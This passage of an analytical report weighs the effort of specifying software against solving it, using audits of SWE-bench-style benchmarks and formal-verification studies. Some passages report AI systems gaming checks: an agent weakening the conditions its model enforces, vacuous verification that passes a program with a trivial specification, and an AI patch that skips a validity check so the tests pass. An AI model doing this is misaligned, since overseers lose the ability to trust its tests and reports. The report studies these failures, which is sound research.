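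The constant $c$ needs some care when a language model does the building. In the theory, the machinery that turns a description into an object is fixed and its length doesn't matter, but a language model contains a great deal of knowledge about what software normally looks like. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and it produced a working agent in a single file. He then gave the same specification to the new agent, which built another one. He notes that earlier and smaller models fail at this. Whether it works for far longer specifications is an open question.

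The model could build a coding agent from a 926-word specification because it already knew how such agents work. This saves building work for anyone whose intent matches what the model would have done anyway, but checking the result still requires a standard for the parts that the specification doesn't mention. Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand, and recommends treating any behavior it doesn't describe as "intentionally undefined".

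### Does specifying cost as much as solving?

The length of a specification doesn't show how much work it takes to write, so the claim of equal effort needs other evidence. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) come close to testing that claim directly in *SWE-Proof*. They took 500 real software issues, each with a known fix, and asked the model Claude Opus 4.8 both to repair the code and to write formal specifications of what a repair should achieve.

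The model's repairs passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which a repair behaved differently from the known fix, and only 58.2% passed this audit. When the model wrote specifications, between 46.0% and 61.4% passed an audit, depending on the formal language. Judged by these audits, the model was about as likely to write a good specification as a good repair.

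That comparison is only rough evidence that specifying takes as much effort as solving. The two audits looked for different faults, and a success rate doesn't measure effort. The specification task also required the model to write a program that provably met its specification, so it included some solving. Combining the two tasks gave more informative results. When the model wrote its own specification before the repair, its results on the hidden tests barely changed, staying between 83.8% and 85.6%. Giving it a correct specification raised the average to 95.1%. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the average only to 88.2%.

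The model also tended to fail at repair and specification on the same issues. When its repair failed the hidden tests, its specification failed the audit 92.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% when the repair passed. The most common fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behavior. A plausible explanation is that the hardest part of both jobs is working out what the issue requires, so a model that gets this wrong will fail at both.

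The way Ma and colleagues produced the correct specifications also supports the objection. They used a pipeline of AI agents that could see the known fix, the faulty code and the hidden tests. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it means every issue was solved before its specification was written.

One of the issues shows why a specification might save so little. A plotting library was cutting off part of some histograms. The specification requires that every point lie inside the plot's bounding box and that each of the four sides touch a point. The repair goes through the points and keeps the smallest and largest coordinates. The specification and the repair are each a few lines long, and neither is difficult for someone who has understood the fault. The known fixes in this benchmark change 14 lines on average, so there isn't much room for a specification to be shorter than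 the solution. In the hexagon problem from Wei's essay, by contrast, anyone can write the standard, and the hard part is finding the arrangement.

The claim of equal effort is therefore true only of some work, but a good deal of everyday software seems to fit the objector's view. Fred Brooks argued decades ago, in *No Silver Bullet*, that the hard part of building software is the "specification, design, and testing" of the underlying concept, and that writing it as code is easier. He grouped specification with design and testing, so his argument doesn't tell us how much of the difficulty belongs to specification alone. But if he was right, AI that writes code quickly removes the easier part and leaves people with the harder one. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* gives a reason to expect this. People usually don't understand the rules of their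 own business until they try to make them precise and find that two rules contradict each other, or that some case fits neither.

### Where the two sides part

Only the modest version of the objection holds in every case: specifying takes effort, and people leave that effort out when they estimate how much work verification takes. Specifying amounts to solving the task when the standard is an answer key that someone could only get by doing the task, and hardly ever otherwise. For any particular task, specifying may take as much effort as solving, and one has to look at the task to find out. Someone who accepts all this can still think that checking is a good or bad way to supervise AI, depending on three further questions.

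Sudoku and the histogram repair differ greatly in how hard they are to specify, and most of the work people want to give AI is like neither. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) calls specifications "the scarce resource" now that AI produces code so fast, but also argues that AI has made them much less work to write. It cites an experiment in which 91.7% of ratings for time saved by AI-written specifications fell in the top two categories, and describes the evidence so far as early.

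The work of writing a specification can be spread over many outputs. The developer Drew Breunig published a library for phrases like "3 hours ago" that contains no code. According to Simon Willison's link blog for 10th January 2026, it consists only of a written specification and a set of tests, from which an agent can produce the library in whatever language a user needs. Breunig thinks this works best for small utilities that nobody has to maintain (*All You Need is Specs?*, 2026). Software such as the Postgres database, by contrast, needs regular security fixes.

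If people can trust an AI to write the specification, their work may shrink to reading and correcting a draft. A language model wrote Monperrus's 926-word specification, and an engineer can read it in under five minutes. But *Specula* (2026), which covers AI-written models of computer systems, warns that an agent trying to meet a goal may weaken the conditions its model is supposed to enforce, and that this is often hard to catch.

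## Evidence from test suites

Coding benchmarks are a good way to find out how well ordinary tests work as specifications. AI systems have submitted thousands of programs to the same tests, and researchers have since checked which verdicts were wrong.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes it as 2,294 repair tasks from 12 widely used Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a public bug report or request that a developer later resolved by changing the code. The AI receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the change, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

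The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the AI has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, which is evidence that the patch resolves the issue. The second group consists of regression tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass. These check that the patch hasn't broken the behavior they cover. A single failure in either group fails the task. But the grader runs only the test files that the developer edited while fixing the issue (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*), so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass.

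SWE-bench grades an AI's patch with tests from the same pull request (a bundle of changes that a developer submits for review) as the human fix. So a solution existed before anyone could use the tests to grade an AI, and the main evidence that the tests work is that this solution passes them. Martinez and Franch note that developers don't have such tests when somebody reports a bug. Someone checking an AI's patch for a new bug is therefore in a much worse position than the SWE-bench grader.

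Other benchmarks rely on existing solutions too. HumanEval+ is an enlarged version of HumanEval, the set of short exercises for which Yang and colleagues wrote formal specifications. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that HumanEval+ adds many generated inputs and takes the expected outputs from reference implementations. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for video-game programming, has purpose-built hidden tests, but it too starts from a working feature. It takes the reference solution from that feature and then deletes the code that the AI has to supply.

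### Tests that reject correct work

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected good patches, so in 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three experts working independently on each. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organization, was confident that only 5% to 10% of these tasks had flaws.

OpenAI looked again and published a much worse result in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing implementation details that a correct patch didn't need to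 share. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for behavior the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state, for example, that a value is a string. The issue included a three-line class and the text the user wanted in the diagram, "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. If an AI puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run, even if the diagram is perfect. A model can pass only by guessing the name or by having seen the human fix in training.

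The user had already supplied an input and the desired result, so anyone could have written a fair test for that one case without solving the problem. They would run the tool on the three-line class and check that the type appears in the diagram. This counts against the stronger forms of the hidden-generation objection. But the test would be a very permissive specification, because a patch that handled only strings would pass.

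The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function missed the root $x = 0$. With $n = 5$, $a = 289$ and $p = 17$, for example, 289 is 17 times 17 and leaves no remainder, so 0 is a root, but the function did not return it. An AI that adds this case has done everything the issue describes. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues at once, and also made the function work when $p$ isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues and the task description covers one. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

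Both suites are over-strict, as this report uses the term. Three experts had reviewed each task and approved it, so reading a test suite is evidently not a reliable way to tell whether it would reject a correct answer. The pylint import, for example, looks harmless unless the reader thinks of a different solution.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of trouble, so the figure doesn't represent the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues make the same point, and say that an estimate for the complete benchmark would need a representative sample. If the engineers judged correctly, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed (82 of 500 tasks), even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. This minimum is well above Epoch AI's range. The sample was also poorly suited to finding over-permissive tests, because a model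 tends to pass tasks whose tests accept too much.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found some evidence on the other side when it asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues these patches covered. The sample is small, and METR didn't choose it at random. METR also addressed a different question from OpenAI's audit, because a test can wrongly reject correct patches that nobody in the sample happened to write. Still, the result suggests that most patches that failed SWE-bench Verified deserved to fail.

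### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) designed the benchmark to be harder and more realistic, with 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects. Wu and colleagues report that its task descriptions also include added requirements and interfaces. Telling the AI which function names to use would have made the pylint test fair, but it also changes the task, because the AI then works from a specification somebody has refined rather than from the issue a user wrote.

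In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its project, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

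It sorted most of the flaws into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of implementation that the description doesn't specify, as in the pylint task.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, as in the sympy task.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

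In February, OpenAI used the name "wide tests" for what it now calls underspecified prompts. The new name places the fault in the description rather than the tests, but either name fits the sympy case, which could be fixed by deleting the tests for the two missing issues or by adding those issues to the description. The right repair depends on what the person asking for the work wanted, which can't be determined from the tests.

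The 30% rate is a better guide to a whole benchmark than the 59.4% rate, because the filter covered every public task. It may be too low, since no human reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. The engineers also reported low-coverage tests more often than the agents did. This was the problem the engineers chose most often, for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

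### Tests that accept wrong work

People have a fair chance of noticing an overly strict test, because someone whose patch is rejected has a reason to complain. Nobody complains when a wrong patch passes, so researchers have to search for tests that are too lenient.

Wang and colleagues describe a clear case, also from sympy. Creating a point in the plane with automatic evaluation switched off produced a false error about imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected sympy's check for imaginary coordinates. An AI tool instead made sympy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. Its patch removed the false error and passed the tests, but sympy would then accept points with imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off.

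The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues mention a collection of 1,988 patches from an earlier repair tool, PraPR. All of them had passed their tests, but researchers had labelled 1,905 wrong and 83 correct. This shows how badly a test suite can work as a specification when a program tries many edits until one passes, though it tells us little about current systems.

Studies of language models since 2025 report very different rates, mainly because they count different things. All figures in this table are for patches that passed SWE-bench Verified.

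| Study | Passing patches | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three tools | Failed the project's full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Certainly wrong on inspection, extrapolated from a sample | About 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Failed a strengthened test suite | 19.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Behaved differently from the reference solution | 29.6% |
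| Ma and colleagues | About 425 from one model | Behaved differently from the reference solution | About 32% |
| METR | Patches from five models | A maintainer would not merge it | About half |

Wang and colleagues got the lowest figure without writing new tests. They ran all the developers' tests, including those that the SWE-bench grader leaves out, and 68 patches failed. They then had a language model search for inputs on which a patch and the reference solution behaved differently, and it found some for 260 patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

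The researchers could not tell whether those 51 patches, about two thirds of the ones they examined, were wrong. They had the issue, the AI's patch, the human fix and an input for which the patch and the fix gave different results. In many of these cases, probably nobody had ever decided what the program should do with that input. To write a specification that covers it, someone would have to make that decision.

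The audit by Ma and colleagues overturned nearly a third of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches. The auditors counted any difference from the reference solution as an error, so some of those patches may have been acceptable. The share is close to the 29.6% that Wang and colleagues found for much older tools. The methods differ too much for a real comparison, but these results give no sign that gaps in the tests matter less with stronger models.

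*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stronger tests, partly by inventing plausible wrong patches for the tests to catch. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One of the paper's examples is less clear than the sympy point. Django, a web framework, has to pass a database password to another program as text, and the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", so it passed 25 patches that leave out the conversion and fail if the password in the settings is a number. *SWE-ABS* counts these patches as wrong, though a developer who had never seen a numeric password might not.

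Making tests stronger can also make them unfair, for a simple reason that Wu and colleagues spell out. A patch has to pass every test in a suite. If $A_i$ is the set of patches that pass test $i$, the suite accepts

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n,$$

and adding another test can only shrink that set or leave it as it was. So new tests can make a suite less permissive but can never make it less strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the tasks depended on peculiarities of the human fix. They corrected these before counting the rejected patches.

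Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Pro is much harder for AI, but its tests don't seem to be any better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

METR's figure is the highest because its standard was the broadest. Four maintainers reviewed AI patches without being told their source and said whether they would merge them. They turned down some for bad style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. They also accepted only 68% of the human fixes that these projects had merged, and the estimate of about half adjusts for that. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback.

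Between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed the tests in those years seem to have done something wrong that a user could encounter. Many more fell short of what a maintainer wanted.

### Tests written for another purpose

A good objection to most of this evidence is that the developers who wrote these tests weren't trying to define a correct solution for every possible programmer. OpenAI explains that tests in pull requests can be too strict because "they are written to validate a specific change". The pylint test did that well. It checked a helper function that the developer had just written, and other people could read the rest of the code. It became unfair only when SWE-bench used it to grade solutions written without knowledge of `get_annotation`. On this view, the audits measure the problems caused by repurposing tests and are weak evidence about how hard it is to write good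 ones.

The reply is right that if 30% of borrowed test suites are broken, it doesn't follow that 30% of suites written to judge any solution would be. It also explains why borrowed suites can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. A developer who has just written a fix knows which function to import, and may see no need to test for mistakes that the fix doesn't contain.

But the reply undermines a common assumption behind the claim that checking takes little effort, namely that the tests already exist. If existing tests are not a fair standard for other people's solutions, someone has to turn them into one. Expert review is the obvious shortcut, but it let through at least 82 flawed tasks out of 500. It is also hard to repeat. *REAP* (2026), which builds benchmarks from the everyday use of a coding assistant and renews them regularly, considers human checking infeasible at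 its volume and automates it.

Rewriting the task description to match the tests has its own drawback. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, warns that fully hidden tests may require over-specific instructions for such long work, because the AI lacks the feedback engineers normally get along the way. Most of its tasks therefore give the AI some checks it can run any number of times, and keep stricter ones for the final score.

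### What it takes to write tests on purpose

The most direct figure for how long it takes to build a purpose-built standard comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks, drawing on open-source projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours, so the full set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

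Besides writing tests, the maintainers spent these hours choosing the task, describing it, writing a rubric for code quality and taking their work through several rounds of review. Even so, much of the process consists of solving the task. The task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, to check whether the standard was too permissive. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the original one to check whether the standard was too strict, and then four more solutions of varying quality to check that the scores ranked them properly.

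The company doesn't say how long a maintainer would need to solve one of these tasks. Its published example requires a programmer to write one function that prints warnings and to use it everywhere the project prints a warning. This is unlikely to take an experienced maintainer a week. If it takes less, specifying the task took longer than solving it would, at least for this task and at that standard of quality. By the company's own analysis, the effort made the verdicts more reliable, with 81% fewer wrong ones than SWE-bench Pro.

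FrontierCode also has a way to avoid the pylint problem. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording each solution uses, so their author doesn't have to foresee every reasonable choice. But the tests are then no longer entirely fixed in advance, and the verdict depends partly on whether the model changed only what it should have.

Less expensive methods exist for people who already have a solution. Yu and colleagues put the cost of their method at $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, compared with $80 for an earlier method. They list its need for a reference solution as a limitation, and people still had to review the new tests for all 500 tasks. Someone checking an AI's answer to an unsolved problem has no reference solution, so they can't use this method.

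Records of ordinary work with coding assistants suggest why tests are hard to write in advance. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned conversations between developers and coding agents into benchmark tasks. For 57.9% of the tasks in their public benchmark, the developer's final code changed no test files, so the tests had to come from somewhere else. In 87.6% of the tasks they reconstructed, the developer added, clarified or revised requirements after the first message. Some of those developers may have known what they wanted from the start and left it out of that message, but the others worked it out while the agent was building, so they couldn't have written the right tests in advance.

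## Evidence from formal specifications

Studies of formal specification mostly use exercises in which someone has already decided what the program should do, so they avoid the problem of developers who change their minds halfway through a job and can't write the right tests in advance. The studies show what it takes to put a known intent into a form that a machine can check.

### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

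A formal specification consists of a *precondition*, which the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which states how the output must relate to the input. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier. The program has to count the whole numbers $x$ from 0 to $L$ for which $ax^2 + bx + c$ is divisible by $d$. The precondition is that $d$ is positive and $L$ is not negative. The postcondition is that the result equals the size of the set of such numbers. If the formula is $x^2$, with $d = 4$ and $L = 5$, the values are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, so the only correct result is 3.

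Write $P$ for the precondition, $Q$ for the postcondition and $C$ for the program. A machine-checked proof establishes that, for every input $x$,

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, C(x)).$$

In words, whenever the input meets the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition. Systems such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) can check proofs of such statements. The formula does not cover inputs that violate $P$, and it assumes that the machinery running the program works. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the correctness of the operating-system kernel that Kleppmann uses as his example, but they had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code worked properly.

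### Sorting every third element

Yang and colleagues wrote their specifications of the 164 HumanEval exercises for a study called COINS. Their worked example, `sort_third`, sorts only every third element of a list, starting with the first. Given 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, it should sort 5, 4 and 2 and leave the other numbers in place, so the correct output is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5.

Each of the three clauses in its postcondition rules out wrong outputs that the other two would accept:

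- *The output is a rearrangement of the input.* Without this clause, a program could return 0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0.
- *Numbers at all other positions stay where they were.* Without it, a program could sort the entire list and return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9.
- *Numbers at every third position are in non-decreasing order.* Without it, a program could return the input unchanged.

No clause directly requires the sorted positions to hold the same numbers as before. The first two clauses together imply this, and somebody had to notice that.

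The specification takes 14 lines of Rocq, while a Python program that satisfies it takes about three, because Python already has a sorting function. Rocq's library similarly shortens the specification by defining "rearrangement".

The formal specification probably also took longer to write than the solution. If the "several person-weeks" that the experts spent were between four and eight, each exercise took them an hour or two, including time spent reviewing each other's work. Many HumanEval exercises have solutions of only a few lines, which an experienced programmer could write in minutes. For exercises this small, the claim that specifying takes as much work as solving seems too weak, at least when the specification has to be formal.

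### What the COINS scores measure

Yang and colleagues then gave the same task to six language models, three leading models of late 2025 and three older ones. Each model received a natural-language description of the exercise and a correct program, which made the task easier than writing a specification for a problem nobody has solved.

The researchers checked for over-strict specifications by asking one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each of about 756 correct pairs of input and output per exercise. They checked for over-permissive ones with *mutation testing*, in which they made small deliberate errors in the correct program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and collected ten wrong results per exercise. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of these wrong results.

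| Author of the 164 specifications | Passed the first correct case | Passed every correct case |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 124 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 2 |

Every model-written specification that passed all the correct cases also passed the test on wrong results, so for the models the last column is also the final score. The best score was 46 out of 164, or 28.05%. Leading models had long been able to write nearly all the HumanEval programs, so this result might seem to show that specifying is much harder than solving.

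That would be a mistake, because the human specifications, in the top row of the table, passed on only 50 exercises, or 30.49%, with the same prover. If the experts' specifications are right, the prover caused all 114 of their failures. A model that wrote specifications as good as the experts' would have scored about 30%, so 28% is close to the most that this test could have shown. One of the human specifications on which the prover failed was the one for `sort_third`. For a list that was already in order, Gemini had to show that the list is a rearrangement of itself. Rocq's library has a ready-made proof of this, but Gemini tried to build its own and made a mistake.

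So a failed proof attempt provides very little evidence about the specification, but a successful proof shows that the specification accepts the pair, because Rocq rejects invalid proofs.

The models certainly caused some of the failures themselves. Of Gemini's specifications, 36 did not compile, so Rocq could not read them as valid statements. Among the three strongest models, the most common cause was confusion between types, such as using natural numbers and integers interchangeably. Most of these are mistakes in Rocq's grammar and are weak evidence of whether the model understood the exercise. They also seem to be becoming less common. In *Beyond Type-checking*, a study from late 2026, Nair, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write Lean specifications for 189 tasks, and between 85% and 96% of the attempts compiled, depending on the set-up.

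Other mistakes were real misunderstandings. One exercise asks for the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several are equally long. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled and looked reasonable, but it required every position where the chosen string appears to come no later than every position where a longest string appears. In the list "a", "a", the string "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so position 1 would have to come no later than position 0. No output can satisfy that for this list, so every program fails the specification.

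The control does not show that Gemini specifies as well as an expert. It used only ten wrong results per exercise, and it catches an over-permissive specification only if a weak prover manages to prove that the specification accepts one of them. Specification quality also made a difference in a separate comparison. When the six models did their own proving, replacing their specifications with the human ones raised the pass rate by 5.08 percentage points on average. Keeping the models' specifications and using Gemini as the prover raised it by 3.05 points.

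Even someone who has an expert's specification may be unable to confirm that a differently worded one agrees with it. At least one model had a passing specification for 59 of the exercises, but only 29 of these were among the experts' 50. Yang and colleagues tried to prove the two specifications equivalent in those 29 cases and succeeded in 9. In three more they could prove only one direction, although they could see from reading the specifications that both meant the same thing.

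### Programs inside specifications

About 65 of the 164 human specifications (39.6%) contain a recursive function that the experts defined themselves and that a computer can run. The specification in the Dafny example also has one, a small function that computes powers. Gonzalez could fairly take this as support, because people with years of experience in formal logic, free to write whatever they liked, found code the best way to express part of the intent in these exercises. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the specifications without such functions, the specifications became longer and less readable, and the prover succeeded less often.

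CLEVER, an earlier benchmark in Lean, forbids runnable specifications. According to Yang and colleagues, this is mainly because a model asked to write a program from such a specification could derive a trivial solution from it. This is a real risk for an exercise like `fib4`, a variant of the Fibonacci numbers that adds the previous four terms, because the definition is again also a program.

But the 39.6% includes any specification with such a function, however small a part it plays. For example, code that finds the greatest length in a list of strings doesn't pick out the first string of that length. The other 99 specifications have no such function. The count supports the claim that specifications often contain code, which is much weaker than Gonzalez's title.

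### Three ways a contract can fail

A precondition and postcondition together are often called a contract. Nair and colleagues point out that a contract can fail in three ways, and that the usual tests check for only two. Their example is a simple program that takes an integer $x$ and returns any integer $y$ greater than $x$. They tried several contracts on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, pairing each input with two right answers ($x+1$ and $x+2$) and two wrong ones ($x$ and $x-1$).

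| Precondition | Postcondition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $y > x$ | all | all | all |
| none | $y \ge x$ | all | half | all |
| none | $y = x + 1$ | half | all | all |
| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | all | all | one third |
| never true | $y > x$ | all | all | none |

The second contract is over-permissive because it accepts $x$ itself. The third is over-strict, but this might not matter. A program that returns $x+1$ does what the person asked, so a contract that allows only this program is strict in the harmless way that Christiano recommended.

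The last two rows are more worrying. Their postcondition is perfect, so they score full marks on a test that looks only at outputs. But a proof only has to show that the postcondition holds *if* the precondition does, so when the precondition is never true, the verifier will accept any program. The contract is over-permissive, because $S(x)$ contains every possible output for each input that the precondition excludes. Erfan and colleagues use "vacuous verification" for the more general problem of a model that gets its program past the verifier with a trivial specification.

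Nair and colleagues built these contracts by hand, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers also tried to score specifications that GPT-5.6 wrote, but mostly showed how hard this is. Of 756 attempts on one benchmark, 469 did not pass, and the evaluation software reported an error in 357 of those. One specification required a sorted list without duplicates and appeared correct, but it scored zero because the software could not determine whether statements containing "for every" were true of a given output.

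### A triangle with an area of 999

The most instructive of their real cases is a task from CLEVER: given the length $a$ of a triangle's side and the height $h$, return the area. The benchmark's authors had written a reference specification by hand. It was evidently meant to require that the result $r$ satisfy

$$(a = 0 \Rightarrow r = 0) \;\land\; (a \neq 0 \Rightarrow 2r/a = h).$$

If the side has no length, the area is zero, and otherwise twice the area divided by the side gives the height. But the first pair of brackets is missing. In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "implies", so the specification actually means

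$$a = 0 \Rightarrow \bigl(r = 0 \;\land\; (a \neq 0 \Rightarrow 2r/a = h)\bigr).$$

The statement now restricts $r$ only when $a = 0$. For a triangle with a side of 2 and a height of 3, $a = 0$ is false, so the statement is true for any $r$, and an answer of 999 passes even though the correct area is 3.

GPT-5.6 had written its own specification for the same task, requiring the result to be $ah/2$ whenever $a$ and $h$ are not negative. An automatic search failed to find a proof that this specification was equivalent to the reference. The AI's version was right and the reference was wrong, but anyone who trusted the reference would have suspected the AI.

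The AI's version is also the solution, because it contains the formula for the area, which a programmer could copy out as the program. CLEVER bans runnable specifications, which may be why it approached the area backwards, through the height, and had to deal with two cases instead of one. If so, the effort to keep the specification separate from the solution introduced the mistake.

The reference specification for adding two numbers is similarly roundabout. It describes the sum as a number that leaves zero when $x$ and then $y$ are subtracted from it, rather than as $x + y$. As Nair and colleagues print it, the specification also has a worse fault, which they don't mention. It requires only that there *exist* some number such that, *if* the program returns that number, the number is the correct sum. There is always a number that the program doesn't return, and choosing it makes the "if" false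 and satisfies the requirement. Even a program that returns 999 for 2 + 2 therefore passes. Nair and colleagues treat this reference as equivalent to $x + y$, which is surely the intended meaning. Automated testing has found other defects in published specifications, but a careful reader can find these two without it, though they are easy to miss.

### Specification, program and proof in large systems

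A specification can be shorter than its program by a much larger margin for an operating-system kernel than for a three-line exercise. Kleppmann's figures for the seL4 kernel compared the proof with the code, but Klein and colleagues also measured the specification.

The kernel's main specification describes what each request to the kernel must achieve, but not how. It has 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C code. However, the two are in different languages, and lines of C tend to be compact. The C code takes 15,000 lines when translated into the specification's notation, so by that fairer measure the specification is about a third as long.

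The difference in effort is larger. The seL4 specification took about 4 person-months to write. The kernel took 2.2 person-years, including a prototype in the language Haskell, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The specification therefore took about 15% as much work as the kernel and 2% as much as the proof. Specifying seL4 took far less effort than verifying it, whereas Yang and colleagues write that specifying a program often takes more.

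These figures are the best evidence in this section against the claim that specifying takes as much work as solving. But 15% is too low, for two reasons. First, the 4 months produced a version that needed a lot of repair. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the main specification and 200 in a more detailed one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the kernel's algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues count the time spent on these changes as part of the proof. Second, the team had designed and built a simpler kernel before anyone began the main specification, so the people who wrote it already knew a good deal about what a solution looked like.

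The seL4 kernel was also unusually convenient to verify. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) notes that the seL4 team wrote its code from scratch and adapted it to suit verification where necessary. Two other projects, on Microsoft's Hyper-V and on a kernel called PikeOS, worked with existing code without adapting it. Hyper-V needed up to three lines of annotation per line of code, and another project needed about 7,700 tokens of annotation for 2,500 tokens of C. These ratios overstate the size of the specification because annotations usually include hints to help the verifier find a proof, though a person or a machine still has to write those hints.

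Klein and colleagues concede that a program proved correct may have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is shorter and easier to reason about than the program, and that the proof eliminates whole classes of bugs, such as crashes.

CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a specification that fits in one sentence. Sandrine Blazy, who helped build it, explained in an interview with ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that the compiled code must behave as the meaning of the source program prescribes. That sentence is easy to write, but making it formal requires defining what every C program means, which Blazy describes as one of the project's first challenges.

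An early version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Coq. About 5,900 of them were the compiler itself, 4,200 defined the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 were proof. A person checking the specification needs to read only the definitions of the source language, which takes 1,100 lines, and the machine language. The other languages are intermediate steps between C and machine instructions, and a mistake in one of their definitions could make the proof fail but couldn't make a false result pass.

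Engineers have a strong reason to keep specifications short even when writing them is easy. According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If a team can divide a system into ten parts, each with a specification a tenth as long as the original, each part takes a hundredth of the effort and all ten together take a tenth. This works only if someone designs the parts to interact so little that the team can verify them separately.

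### Theorem statements as specifications

Mathematics provides the best case for short specifications. A theorem's statement is the specification, any valid proof is an acceptable output, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so the number of operations needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{2.25}$. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the Lean file stating the theorem is short and readable. The file defines a simple kind of program that can add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one step. It requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. Then it states that this exponent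 is 9/4.

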